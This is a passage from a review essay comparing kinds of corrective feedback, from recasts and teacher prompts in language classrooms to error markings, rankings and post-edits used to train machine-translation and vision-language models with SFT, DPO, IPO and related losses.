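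The meta-analyses have found that feedback helps, but they differ on how well recasts compare with the alternatives. Mackey and Goo (2007) found that recasts work, with significantly larger effects in laboratories than in classrooms. They had too few studies to say whether recasts were more or less helpful than other feedback. Lyster and Saito (2010), who included only classroom studies, found medium effects for recasts and large ones for teacher prompts. The difference was significant when they compared each group's scores before and after the feedback, but that comparison also includes whatever the learners gained from the accompanying lessons.

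Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in setting. In a laboratory, a learner usually talks to one person, who corrects one kind of error consistently. Sato argues that this makes recasts easier to recognise as corrections, and that some experimenters made them more obvious still. In the best-known classroom experiment in favour of recasts, by Doughty and Varela (1998), for example, the teacher first repeated the student's error with added stress and gave the right form only if the student failed to correct it. Lyster and Ranta object that this mainly tests a teacher prompt, with the recast as a fallback.

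Researchers also disagree about how long the effects last. Li (2010) pooled 33 studies and found that feedback had a medium effect overall, and that it lasted. The effect of implicit feedback, which includes recasts, held up better than that of explicit feedback. In the experiment on "-ed", however, the advantage of the more explicit feedback grew over time. Muranoi (2000) worked with 114 Japanese college students on the English indefinite article. Those who got a grammar explanation after a speaking task did better on the first posttest than those who discussed meaning instead, but five weeks later there was no difference.

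Burrill's *How Useful are Recasts?* describes a study by Han (2002) that followed eight adult learners of English through eight weeks of storytelling sessions. The four who received recasts used tenses much more consistently than the four who did not, and the difference was still there a month later. But the study compared recasts only with no correction, and groups of four are too small to show much about learners in general.

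Burrill also reviews a study in which the kind of feedback that produced more immediate repairs did not produce higher scores on a later test. Loewen and Philp (2006) observed 17 hours of meaning-focused English lessons in classes with 118 adults, and later tested students on the errors their teachers had corrected. During the lessons, students responded successfully to 83% of elicitations, in which the teacher prompts the student for the right form, and to 60% of recasts. On the test, they got 50% of the elicited forms right and 59% of the recast ones. The difference in test scores was not significant, and without a pretest the study could not measure how much the students had improved.

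### The dispute over recasts and teacher prompts

In 2013, Goo and Mackey argued that researchers should stop comparing recasts with other kinds of feedback. Learners rarely try again after a recast, whereas a teacher's prompt makes them do so. If they do better after prompts, the reason could be the extra attempt rather than the information in the feedback.

Goo and Mackey had other criticisms of the classroom experiments. The recast group got one kind of feedback, while the teacher-prompt group got several. The experiments also combined feedback with grammar teaching, and many of the learners already knew something about the target form. Goo and Mackey recommended that researchers control what happens after the feedback, so that either all the groups produce the form again or none do.

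Lyster and Ranta replied that recasts and teacher prompts are worth comparing because they differ, and that teachers have to choose between them. They denied that prompts have all the advantages, since learners who get recasts hear the right form every time. They granted that combining several kinds of prompt might add to the effect, but pointed out that the groups did not differ in the amount of feedback. They also argued that grammar teaching was not a confound, because the control groups in the studies got the same teaching.

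The best evidence against a large advantage from trying again is an experiment by Lyster and Izquierdo (2009) with 25 adult learners of French. Learners who received teacher prompts could try again, while those who received recasts could not. Both groups improved about equally on French grammatical gender, including on the later tests. With only 25 learners, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

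Goo had meanwhile tried the stricter design himself, in an experiment published in 2012. Learners completed fill-in-the-blank exercises and received either recasts or statements of the rule, with no chance to correct themselves afterward. Both feedback groups did better than the control group, and neither did better than the other. Lyster and Ranta point out that the control group did not do the exercises, so its lower scores may reflect less practice. They also doubt that any teacher would respond to every error by reciting the same rule.

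Both sides have a point, because they are asking different questions. A teacher can use a comparison of the two techniques as they occur in lessons, extra attempts included, to learn which works better. But Goo and Mackey are right that such a comparison can't show which part of the feedback produces the improvement. The experiment on "-ed" has this weakness. The recast supplied only the form and the hint supplied only the rule, so the scores can't show how much either contributed.

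Some comparisons avoid the problem because both groups get the right form. Sachs and Polio's experiments are the best of these, since the learners saw the same replacements and all of them revised their texts. Havranek and Cesnik (2003) studied spoken correction, using 1,700 corrections from ordinary English lessons for 207 university students. Students did better on later tests when a recast came with an explicit statement that the answer was wrong than when it came alone. But the teachers chose how to respond, and they may have rejected answers openly when the errors were simpler or the students more confident. Eliciting the right form from the student worked better than either, though that finding is open to Goo and Mackey's objection.

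Part of the finding from Leeman's experiment with Spanish agreement also still holds. Both the recast group and the emphasis group heard correct forms, and it made no difference whether those forms came in response to an error. This is consistent with a benefit from marking errors, because a recast leaves the error unmarked. But it suggests that supplying the right form just after the wrong one is not always enough to make learners compare the two.

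Young children learning their first language seem more ready to make that comparison. Kim, in *Issues of Corrective Feedback in Second Language Acquisition*, cites an experiment by Saxton (1997) with children averaging five years old. They were far more likely to reproduce a correct irregular past tense when they heard it as a correction than as an ordinary example. However, this result concerns what the children said at the time, and Kim warns that such responses may reflect only a temporary change.

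It is also possible to learn something from the cases in which teacher prompts lose their advantage. Yang and Lyster (2010) compared recasts with teacher prompts for Chinese university students learning the English past tense. Teacher prompts worked better for regular verbs, but the two worked equally well for irregular ones. Students in the teacher-prompt group had more opportunities to try again with both kinds of verb, so extra attempts alone can't explain why only regular verbs benefited. A regular past tense follows a rule that a student can retrieve and apply, while "went" has to be learned as a separate word. Hearing "went" is therefore more useful than hearing one more regular form. (Extra attempts might also help more with rules than with memorised forms, which would bring the objection back in a weaker version.)

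Prior knowledge matters in a similar way. In an experiment by Ammar and Spada (2006), young learners of English with high pretest scores benefited equally from recasts and teacher prompts, but those with low scores learned less from recasts than from prompts. This doesn't fit well with the idea that weaker learners most need to be given the answer. Perhaps they also had the most trouble recognising that a recast was a correction.

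Comparisons with a control group that did the same tasks also avoid the objection, as long as the question is only whether a technique helps. Lyster's 2004 experiment had 148 children aged 10 and 11 in French immersion classes. Three groups were taught about grammatical gender, one with recasts, one with teacher prompts and one without feedback. A fourth group was not taught about it. Two rounds of tests, eight weeks apart, gave eight measures in total. The teacher-prompt group did better than the fourth group on all eight, the recast group did so on five, and the group without feedback did so on four. So recasts added little to the teaching. According to Lyster and Ranta, recasts did worse than teacher prompts in written tests but equally well in spoken ones.

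### The teacher's effort

None of these comparisons includes a measure of the teacher's time per correction. The closest substitute is the length of the replies in the experiment on "-ed". In one pair of examples from Ellis and colleagues, the recast was one word, "Visited", and the hint was six. They judged the interruption too brief to disturb the conversation. The five-word difference is small compared with the time a teacher spends listening for errors, which is the same for both kinds of correction.

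The two written formats that Sachs and Polio compared require the teacher to work out the same replacements. Crossing out the old words takes little extra effort when the teacher corrects by hand on the learner's own page, while a clean reformulation also requires copying out the rest of the text. The marked corrections, which led to more accurate revisions, were therefore probably no more work to produce.

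## Translators correcting, marking and ranking machine translations

Machine translation provides better evidence than the classroom on how much effort feedback takes, because annotation software can log every click and keystroke. Two user studies from Heidelberg University compared kinds of feedback on machine-translated TED talks. Their translation models are long obsolete, so their training results are only of historical interest. Their findings about annotators remain more relevant, since people still give the same kinds of feedback.

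### Ratings and rankings

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler compared rankings with 5-point ratings. An earlier attempt to train a translation system on 148,000 star ratings from an e-commerce site had failed, and they suspected that the ratings were too unreliable to learn from.

Researchers collected 400 pairs of English translations of German sentences. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time, from "very bad" to "very good". Another 14 saw them in pairs and chose the better one or "no preference". Raters saw some items twice, to check whether their own answers were consistent. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

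| Agreement (alpha) | 5-point ratings | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Between all raters | 0.231 | 0.239 |
| Between the most self-consistent raters | 0.506 (8 of 16 raters) | 0.391 (5 of 14 raters) |
| Between all raters, without the most disputed items | 0.324 | 0.352 |
| Of raters with themselves | 0.401 | 0.509 |

With everyone included, this study found no difference in agreement between ratings and rankings, and without the most disputed items, agreement was slightly higher for rankings. Later work has still cited the study as evidence that rankings are less reliable. Berger and colleagues give that as a reason to use post-edits as preferences instead, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) reports agreement of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for rankings. Those figures leave out half of the people who rated and almost two thirds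 of those who ranked. One advantage of ratings is that researchers can adjust them for how harsh each rater is. This alone raised agreement from 0.231 to 0.282, and the filtered figures for ratings include it.

The raters found ranking slightly easier, scoring it 5.7 on a scale where 10 meant very easy, compared with 4.8 for rating. They all preferred "multicellular communities" to "multi-tent communities". They disagreed over two translations of nearly equal quality, one saying that some plans "offered the people something" between two and 59 funds and the other that they "offered people anything" between two and 59 funds.

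Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward model to predict the ratings and fitted another to the rankings with the Bradley-Terry model. They tested both on 1,314 new translations by correlating the predicted rewards with translation edit rate (TER), which measures how much editing a translation needs to match a human reference. A good reward model should show a strong negative correlation, because better translations need less editing. Both correlations were weak, at −0.219 for the model trained on ratings and −0.131 for the one trained on rankings.

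They attribute the difference partly to reliability, but their control experiment makes that doubtful. In it, they trained both reward models on artificial feedback, which was computed from reference translations and so free of disagreement between raters. The ratings model improved to −0.257, while the rankings model stayed at −0.131. This isn't conclusive, because the artificial preferences may have been a poor signal for other reasons. A simpler explanation is that the rankings contained less information. Not counting repeats, each person who rated everything gave 800 ratings carrying at most 2.3 bits each, while each person who ranked gave 400 judgements carrying at most 1.6 bits each.

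Finally, they used each reward model to train a translation model by reinforcement learning. BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations from 0 to 100, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the ratings model and to 27.8 with the rankings model. Fine-tuning on reference translations of TED talks could have added up to 7 points.

### Correcting and marking

Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, studied a third option, error marking, in which the annotator points out the wrong words without correcting them. This is much like a teacher prompting a learner, except that the learner then gets to try again.

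Ten native speakers of German, eight of them students of translation or interpreting, each worked on 300 sentences that a model had translated from English. They corrected 100 sentences, then marked the wrong words in another 100, and for each of the last 100 chose whether to correct or mark. Everyone corrected first, so practice may have made the marking a little faster.

Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one. A statistical model that adjusted for differences between annotators, talks and sentence lengths estimated the difference at 42 seconds. Correcting also took 0.6 clicks and keystrokes per character, against 0.03 for marking. The paper concludes that marking needs "several orders of magnitude" less effort, which overstates the measured savings of a factor of five in time and twenty in clicks and keystrokes.

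Given the choice, annotators marked 62% of the sentences, although six of the ten said they generally preferred correcting. Many chose to correct when words were missing or in the wrong order, because marking can't show either problem. For example, the model left "ordinarily" out of its translation of "They would ordinarily support fish and other wildlife", so there was no wrong word to click on.

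Annotators agreed with each other more when correcting translations than when marking errors (an alpha of 0.542 against 0.201), and they also agreed more with themselves (0.820 against 0.522). To put both kinds of feedback on one scale, Kreutzer and colleagues reduced each annotation to the share of words changed or marked in the sentence. The figures therefore measure agreement on how bad a sentence was, not on where the errors were. Two people who each mark one word in a sentence agree perfectly on this measure, even if they mark different words.

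Translators can agree more on where errors are than on how much of the text to mark. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024) had three professional translators mark the same sentences from software documentation. Agreement, measured by average alpha, was 0.306 for the share of words marked and 0.466 for the individual words. The trial covered only 43 sentences and included no corrections for comparison.

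### Unnecessary changes and surviving errors

Agreement was higher for corrections, but the annotators also made many changes to sentences that were already accurate and fluent. Kreutzer and colleagues call this over-editing. When correcting, the annotators left only 3 sentences (0.29%) untouched, compared with 273 (26.2%) when marking, although the machine translations were of similar quality. They also changed more than twice as many words as they marked. Part of this difference is legitimate, because a correction can add missing words.

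The model translated "It was a thick forest" as "Es war ein dicker Wald", using the German word for a thick book or a fat person. The annotator replaced "dicker" with the right word, "dichten", but also replaced the plain "war" ("was") with the wordier "handelte sich um". Training on this correction, whether with SFT or as an edit pair, teaches the model both changes.

Annotators also missed subtler mistranslations while fixing more obvious problems. The model turned the program name "cadnano" into "Caboano", and the annotator left the wrong name in the corrected sentence. In another sentence, a speaker said "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", apparently meaning the present-day ocean. The model's translation used "today" for the time of looking, and the annotator kept that reading but changed the word to "täglich" ("daily"). Kreutzer and colleagues compare this to the game of telephone,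 in which each player passes on the previous player's mistake.

If a translator's correction misses an error, SFT on the corrected translation raises the probability of that error, as if the translator had approved it. DPO on the original and corrected versions is safer in one respect, because it does not train on errors that come before the first edit, where the two versions are identical.

Editors do not always over-edit. In the two sets of post-edits that Berger and colleagues used, editors left 57% of the software texts in Russian unchanged, but only 6% of the Wikipedia sentences in German.

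Highlighting possible errors could help editors catch the ones they miss. For *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) recruited 42 professional translators, 24 of whom corrected the same machine translations with or without highlighted words. The highlights came from earlier human corrections or from software. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as a deleted "no", and editors who saw highlights corrected 16–20% more of them.

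Highlights had no consistent effect on the amount of editing. Translators into Italian edited more than twice as much with highlights as without, while translators into Dutch edited a third less. The highlights didn't consistently make translators faster either, and most translators didn't think the highlights helped.

### Training on corrections and markings

To compare the two kinds of feedback as training data, Kreutzer and colleagues fine-tuned the translation model on about 1,000 annotated sentences of each kind. For the corrections they used SFT. For the markings they used a weighted version of the same loss:

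$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mark}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \delta_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y$ is the model's own translation, and the weight $\delta_t$ is 0.5 for each unmarked token and −0.5 for each marked one. Training raises the probability of the unmarked tokens and lowers that of the marked ones, but it doesn't show the model what should replace the marked tokens.

| Training data | BLEU |
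|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.9 |
| All corrections | 24.6 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 24.1 |
| All markings | 24.6 |
| Random markings | 24.1 |

Collecting one fifth of the corrections took about as long as collecting all the markings. For that same annotation time, marking gained 0.7 points and correcting 0.2. Marking became more efficient from about five and a half hours of total annotation time.

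For the same number of sentences, corrections may have been slightly better than markings. Training on corrections led to significantly higher scores on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a reference. In a sample of 120 translations for each method, three bilingual raters also preferred the new translation to the original model's in 49% of cases after training on corrections and 43% after training on markings. Over-editing may also have lowered the BLEU score for corrections by teaching the model wording that differs from the references.

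It is less clear that the gain from markings came from knowing where the errors were. When Kreutzer and colleagues gave all the words in a sentence the same weight, based on the share that annotators had marked, BLEU was 24.5, almost as high as with the marks themselves. Random marks did worse, but they covered half of all words, probably many more than the annotators had marked. That comparison shows only that bad marks are worse than good ones.

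### Newer evidence on error marking

A larger experiment makes a stronger case for using the location of errors. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, trained translation models with 602 million parameters on error marks that professional translators had made for an annual competition. There were about 28,000 marked translations from English to German and 31,000 from Chinese to English. For each marked passage the loss is

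$$-|w| \log(1 - p_{\text{span}})$$

where $w$ is the severity of the error and $p_{\text{span}}$ is the probability the model gives to the whole passage. The model can reduce this loss by making any part of the passage unlikely. Suppose the error is "disguise", which the model writes as "dis" and "guise". After "dis", the ending "guise" is perfectly reasonable, so the model can learn to avoid "dis" and leave "guise" alone. Words before the first error get the ordinary SFT loss, and the method ignores unmarked words after it.

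For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also reduced the same marks to ranked pairs, preferring the translation with the lower total error score, and trained with DPO. Training on the marks lowered the English-German model's score on MetricX, an automatic measure on which lower is better, from 4.20 to 2.94. DPO lowered it to 3.79, and SFT on all the translations, including those with errors, lowered it to 3.57. For Chinese-English, training on the marks and DPO gave similar MetricX scores (4.09 and 4.07), but training on the marks gave a much better score on a second measure, COMET.

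The advantage over SFT shrinks when SFT uses cleaner data. When the researchers added human reference translations and limited SFT to these and unmarked translations, it scored 2.95 for English-German, against 2.88 for training on marks. Most of the benefit of marks may therefore come from keeping errors out of the training text. Ignoring the words after the first error was also the most valuable part of the method for English-German, though it made no difference on MetricX for Chinese-English.

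Research on summaries has found something similar. *Text2Grad* (2025) turns written feedback into rewards for particular passages. Even a weighting scheme that the researchers rejected scored 0.237 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text, compared with 0.196 for rewards on every token.

Marks can also help a language model without training. Berger and colleagues put them in the input to Llama 13B and asked it to correct its own translation, which is close to a teacher prompt. In a manual check of 100 sentences, the marks raised the share with correct fixes to the marked words from 32% to 67%. GPT-3.5, a stronger model, gained little. It changed 77% of the marked words without seeing the marks and 78% with them, though with the marks it made fewer changes elsewhere.

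Professional annotators still disagree a great deal. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) measured how much annotators agreed on which of two translations from 2023 was better. For English-German, alpha was 0.235 when annotators marked errors in one translation at a time, 0.240 when they only ranked, and 0.359 when they marked errors in both translations side by side. The ranking figure is almost identical to that of the Heidelberg students in 2018. For Chinese-English, the three figures were closer together (0.218, 0.238 and 0.251), but side-by-side marking again gave the highest agreement.

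The five-to-one saving over correction applies to marking errors with simple clicks. Professional marking usually also requires a type and a severity for each error, and Song and colleagues estimate that ranking costs about a third less than this fuller marking. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) dropped the error types and cut the time by 32%, with higher agreement. Simple marking and ranking may therefore cost about the same, though these estimates come from different studies. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) also found a small gap for pairs of long chat answers, where marking passages took 455 seconds and ranking took 419. Having someone check existing marks saves little time, since *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found that a second pass took only 2% less time than the first for English-German and 12% less for Chinese-English.

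The most recent figures on whether annotators mark the same errors come from *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026). It measures agreement with an F1 score, which is 1 when two annotators mark all the same errors and 0 when they have none in common. Professionals scored only 0.51, even though two marks counted as the same if they shared a single character. When the severity also had to match, they scored 0.45 on major errors and 0.33 on minor ones. Agreement was also low in *Real-World Summarization* (2025), where two people marking errors in summaries scored 0.34 on one set and 0.28 on another.

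Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs as Span Annotators* that language models mark errors at a fraction of the cost per mark of skilled people, but agree with them only moderately. The four models that Almaghout and colleagues tested scored between 0.39 and 0.44 against the professionals. Three of them ran with little or no reasoning, so these scores may underestimate what models can do.

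The models also systematically overrated translations in the wrong variety of Arabic. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were actually in Modern Standard Arabic. The instructions said to score translations in the wrong variety zero, and the human annotators did so, but the models gave them high scores because they were otherwise accurate.

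## Training a translation model on post-edits as references and as preferences

Companies often have professional translators correct machine translations before publication. They publish the corrected version, called a post-edit, and usually discard the machine's version. If they later train a model on the post-edits, they use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), as they would with any other human translations. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger and colleagues kept both versions and tested whether the discarded one could improve training. They used the same human corrections and varied only the training method.

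Berger and colleagues argue that a post-edit gives a more reliable preference than a ranking. An annotator who ranks translations has to choose between two existing texts, and annotators often disagree. A post-editor starts with one text and sets out to write a better one, so the preference exists before the second text does, which is why they call it reliable "by construction".

This argument shows what the editor intended, but editors also miss errors and make unnecessary changes. The researchers did not have other people check the corrections. But the post-edits scored higher on average than the machine translations on XCOMET-XXL, a neural network trained to predict human judgements of translation quality. Out of 100, the post-edits scored 97.01 for German and 93.78 for Russian, compared with 94.47 and 91.35 for the machine translations.

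### SFT, IPO and their combinations

The first method was SFT on the post-edit alone. The second used both texts, with a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO) called identity preference optimization (IPO), which comes from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Let $h = g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l)$ be the DPO margin before multiplication by $\beta$, with the post-edit as $y_w$ and the machine translation as $y_l$. The IPO loss is

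$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as $h$ grows. When annotators disagree about a pair, their opposing verdicts limit $h$. But in an edit pair the post-edit is always preferred, and under the Bradley-Terry model a text is certain to win only if its reward is infinitely higher, as *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes. DPO can then overfit the pairs and effectively ignore the penalty for drifting from the reference model. IPO instead has a finite target of $h = 1/(2\beta)$, and its loss rises again if $h$ grows past that value.

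The target comes from a change in the goal. DPO starts from an unbounded reward, while IPO starts from the probability of winning a comparison. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the best model for that goal as

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{p(y)/\beta}$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a randomly drawn competitor. Suppose the competitor is equally likely to be the post-edit or the machine translation, and that a text has even odds against itself. The post-edit then wins three quarters of the time and the machine translation one quarter. The difference is one half, and dividing it by $\beta$ gives the target.

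The third method added the SFT loss on the post-edit to the IPO loss. Berger and colleagues call this combined loss dCPO, after contrastive preference optimization (CPO), an earlier method that adds SFT to a form of DPO. The last two methods began with SFT, then one continued with IPO and the other with dCPO.

The finite target made little difference. The researchers averaged log-probabilities over tokens and set $\beta$ to 0.1, which gives a target of 5. On the German test set, the average gap between post-edits and machine translations was 0.05 before training and never exceeded 0.16 afterward. The largest gap for Russian was 0.42. Because the models stayed far below the target, the loss always pushed them to widen the gap, and the study can't show whether stopping at a fixed margin helps.

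A single target may also be unsuitable for edits. Berger and colleagues point out that when two versions share a long opening, the few remaining words have to supply the whole difference.

### Results for German and Russian

The researchers fine-tuned Tower-Base, a multilingual language model that its developers had not yet trained to follow instructions. They used 7,000 English-German examples from Wikipedia and 9,290 English-Russian examples from Microsoft Office software texts. Other systems had produced the machine translations, so neither text in a pair came from Tower-Base. These are the XCOMET-XXL scores without reference translations:

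| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| SFT | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| IPO | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| Combined loss | 97.51 | 93.73 |
| SFT, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 |
| SFT, then combined loss | 97.57 | 94.76 |

All the methods worked for German. IPO alone was not significantly better than SFT, but the combined loss was, so the discarded machine translations contained useful information. Running SFT before the combined loss brought no further significant gain on this metric. For Russian, SFT followed by the combined loss was significantly better than every other method.

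The untrained model scored even lower on Russian than the IPO model, so training did not cause IPO's low score. The untrained model often translated its instructions into Russian and ignored the sentence it was supposed to translate. IPO didn't fix this because it only trained the model to prefer one text over another, and the model was not going to produce either.

After IPO training, the model gave the post-edit a higher probability than the machine translation in 62% of edited Russian test pairs, up from 59%. But both texts became less probable overall, an example of likelihood displacement. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) explains that IPO controls the ratio between the two probabilities and doesn't keep either one close to its starting point. The SFT term trains the model to produce the post-edit, and adding it raised the score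 to 93.73.

SFT had the opposite weakness, making the machine translations more probable as well as the post-edits, although the machine translations were not in its training data. For Russian, the machine translations gained more than the post-edits, so the average gap between them shrank from 0.16 to 0.13. Preference training widened the gap, but even the best models gave the machine translation a higher probability in about three out of ten edited pairs.

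These results come from one base model and automatic metrics. The researchers also used XCOMET-XL, a smaller version of the metric in the table, to decide when to stop training, which may have favoured models that score well on XCOMET. Models that started with SFT also got the best scores on a different metric, MetricX. Several models outscored the professional post-edits, but without human evaluation it is hard to know whether their translations were better.

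The study also had no model trained on human rankings, so although it shows that post-edits can serve as preferences, it doesn't show that they work better than ranked pairs.

Using a human translation as the preferred text doesn't always help. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, trained a translation model with CPO, preferring human translations written from scratch to machine translations. For translation into English, its score on a version of XCOMET fell from 87.80 to 81.95, while SFT on the same human translations raised it to 88.04. A translation written from scratch may differ from the machine's version in many ways unrelated to errors, which could explain the drop. A post-edit usually has fewer such differences. But the two studies used different models and losses, so comparing them doesn't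 directly test this explanation.

### Lowering the probability of deleted words

Comparing a post-edit with the original also shows which words the editor removed. *Enhancing Supervised Learning with Contrastive Markings in Neural Machine Translation Training* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2023) used such comparisons to mark errors automatically. Before each pass through the training data, the model retranslated every sentence, and a program marked the tokens in each new translation that the human version lacked. Training combined SFT on the human version with the weighted loss that Kreutzer and colleagues had used for human error markings.

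The markings can be crude. In translating "To remove the highlighting, unmark the menu entry", the model rendered "unmark" as "markieren", which means "mark", and the program rightly penalised it. But the program also penalised "zu entfernen", a correct translation of "to remove", because the human version used a verb meaning "to switch off".

On 7,000 post-edited Wikipedia sentences, SFT alone gave a translation edit rate (TER) of 31.3, measured against the post-edits, and adding the markings lowered it to 30.7. The researchers also trained a copy of the model to imitate the system that had produced the original translations. This copy's TER was 30.8 with SFT alone and 30.4 with SFT and the markings.

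Imitation had already lowered the error rate from 37.8 to 31.6 before the model trained on any post-edits, so the copy ended up better but gained less from the corrections themselves. This weakens the suggestion that a model learns more from feedback on its own kind of output.

Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, applied a similar idea to medical notes. An AI system summarised conversations between doctors and patients, and doctors and scribes corrected the summaries as part of their normal work. The training method, SALT, aligns the two versions and uses a loss of $-\log(1-p)$ for deleted tokens and $-\log p$ for kept or added ones, where $p$ is the model's probability for the token.

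Suppose an editor changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". Training lowers the probability of "takes", "one" and "daily" in the original, and raises the probability of "doesn't want to take" in the edited version and of "patient" and "aspirin" in both.

GPT-2, a small model even then, scored 0.394 on ROUGE-1 when trained with SALT on 1,279 examples. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with the edited summary. The model scored 0.381 with SFT and 0.379 in the better of two DPO runs. Yao and colleagues argue that DPO suits edits badly because it penalises the whole original summary, although most of its words are also in the corrected one. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024) makes the same argument.

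This explanation is only partly right. Words before the first change cancel out in DPO, so the problem can arise only after that point. Unlike DPO, SALT also raises the probability of the corrected text directly, as SFT does, so a comparison with the combined loss would have been fairer.

In a larger comparison without DPO, adding the penalty for deleted words to SFT raised ROUGE-1 from 57.8 to 58.4 out of 100. The resulting summaries contained 5% fewer of the words that editors had deleted, but also 7% fewer of the words that editors had added.

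### Choosing between correct terms

Some corrections replace a word that would be right in another context. Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits*, studied company terminology, where the dictionary gives 27 German translations of the English word "transfer", including "Übergabe" for handing over goods and "Übertragung" for sending data. They collected 123,518 examples in which an editor had replaced the machine's choice of dictionary translation with another from the dictionary.

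Tower-Base used the editor's term 36.1% of the time before training and 53.7% after SFT on the post-edits. GPT-4.1 used it 43.5% of the time without fine-tuning. Giving GPT-4.1 the dictionary lowered this to 37.1%, even though it then used a valid translation 98.2% of the time. The dictionary didn't indicate which valid term the company's editors would choose.

After SFT, the model still repeated the original machine translation's mistake 34.4% of the time. The researchers then trained it with SFT and preference losses, each applied both to the full sentence and to the term tokens alone. While preparing these runs, they found that the IPO preference loss could overwhelm the SFT loss when the IPO target was much larger than the initial gap between the two texts. They therefore made the preference loss grow more slowly at large distances and gave SFT ten times as much weight.

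With all four losses, accuracy rose significantly, to 56.3%. SFT with extra weight on the correct terms reached 55.8% without using the rejected terms, although that gain was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from emphasizing the correct terms, and little from using the rejected ones. Training only on the terms also reached about 56% but significantly lowered general translation quality.

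### Corrections of an older system

A post-edit may improve on the text it corrects and still be worse than a newer model's output. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) tested this with a 120-billion-parameter model and about 24,000 English-Hindi post-edits of older systems' translations. They selected corrections that made the style more conversational or fixed punctuation, areas where the new model still needed to improve. Another language model then judged whether each translation passed seven quality checks.

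SFT raised the share of translations that passed all seven by only 1.8 percentage points, and DPO lowered it by 0.4, which is within the noise. The researchers' own method, StalePO, raised it by 14.9 points. StalePO pushes down the probability of both the old translation and its post-edit, pushing harder on the old translation. It also penalises the model if its own original translation becomes less probable, and limits how much the probabilities can change at each token. None of these three parts made much difference alone.

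Professional translators checked 2,000 segments and found a similar gain of 13.8 points, mostly in style and fluency. The share of segments that passed the accuracy check fell by 3.5 points, mainly because the model left more phrases untranslated.

SFT also raised BLEU (here, overlap with the post-edits) by 8.4 points, even though the quality checks showed little improvement. StalePO lowered BLEU slightly. These results are a reason to be cautious about the gains in the two 2023 studies, which also measured similarity to human-edited text.

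Collecting new post-edits for each model would avoid the problem, but Dhaipule and colleagues say this is too expensive for services that translate millions of segments a month. A stronger language model can do the editing instead, as *North Small Translate* (2026) describes, but the corrections then depend on that model's judgement.

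## Correcting false statements in image descriptions (RLHF-V)

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to change only what was false, whereas translators' post-edits mix corrections of errors with changes of style. The annotators worked on answers from Muffin, a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written request and responds in text. Such models often mention things that aren't in the image, an error researchers call hallucination.

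The annotators corrected answers to about 1,400 requests. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%. Most of the others concerned attributes or actions.

### Three kinds of difference between two answers

Yu and colleagues divide the difference between a preferred answer and a dispreferred one into three parts:

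$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the behaviour people want, such as describing only what the image shows. $Y_s$ is any spurious pattern that accompanies the preferred answers but has nothing to do with why people prefer them, such as frequent use of a certain word. $Y_n$ is random variation in wording, which only slows learning. $Y_s$ doesn't average out over many pairs, and a model can learn it instead of the wanted behaviour.

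Suppose a model writes "Two dogs are sleeping on a red sofa" about a photo in which the sofa is blue. An annotator changes only "red" to "blue", so nearly all of the difference between the two descriptions is $Y_p$.

Corrections can have their own patterns, though. If the model mentions a cat that isn't there, there may be no true statement to replace it with, so the annotator will probably delete it. Because so many corrections are about objects, the preferred answers may well mention fewer things than the originals. A model could learn from this to mention less in general, and so leave out things that are in the image.

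### Giving the corrected words more weight

In ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO), the words before the first edit cancel out, but the words after it count as much as the edit itself. Yu and colleagues' variant, dense DPO, gives the edit more weight. It replaces the log-probability of each answer in the DPO loss with a weighted average over tokens:

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t \in U} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{t \in C} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big], \qquad N = |U| + \gamma\,|C|$$

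Here $x$ is the image and the request, $U$ is the set of unchanged tokens in the answer $y$, $C$ is the set of changed tokens, and $\gamma$ is 5. The same average applies to the reference model.

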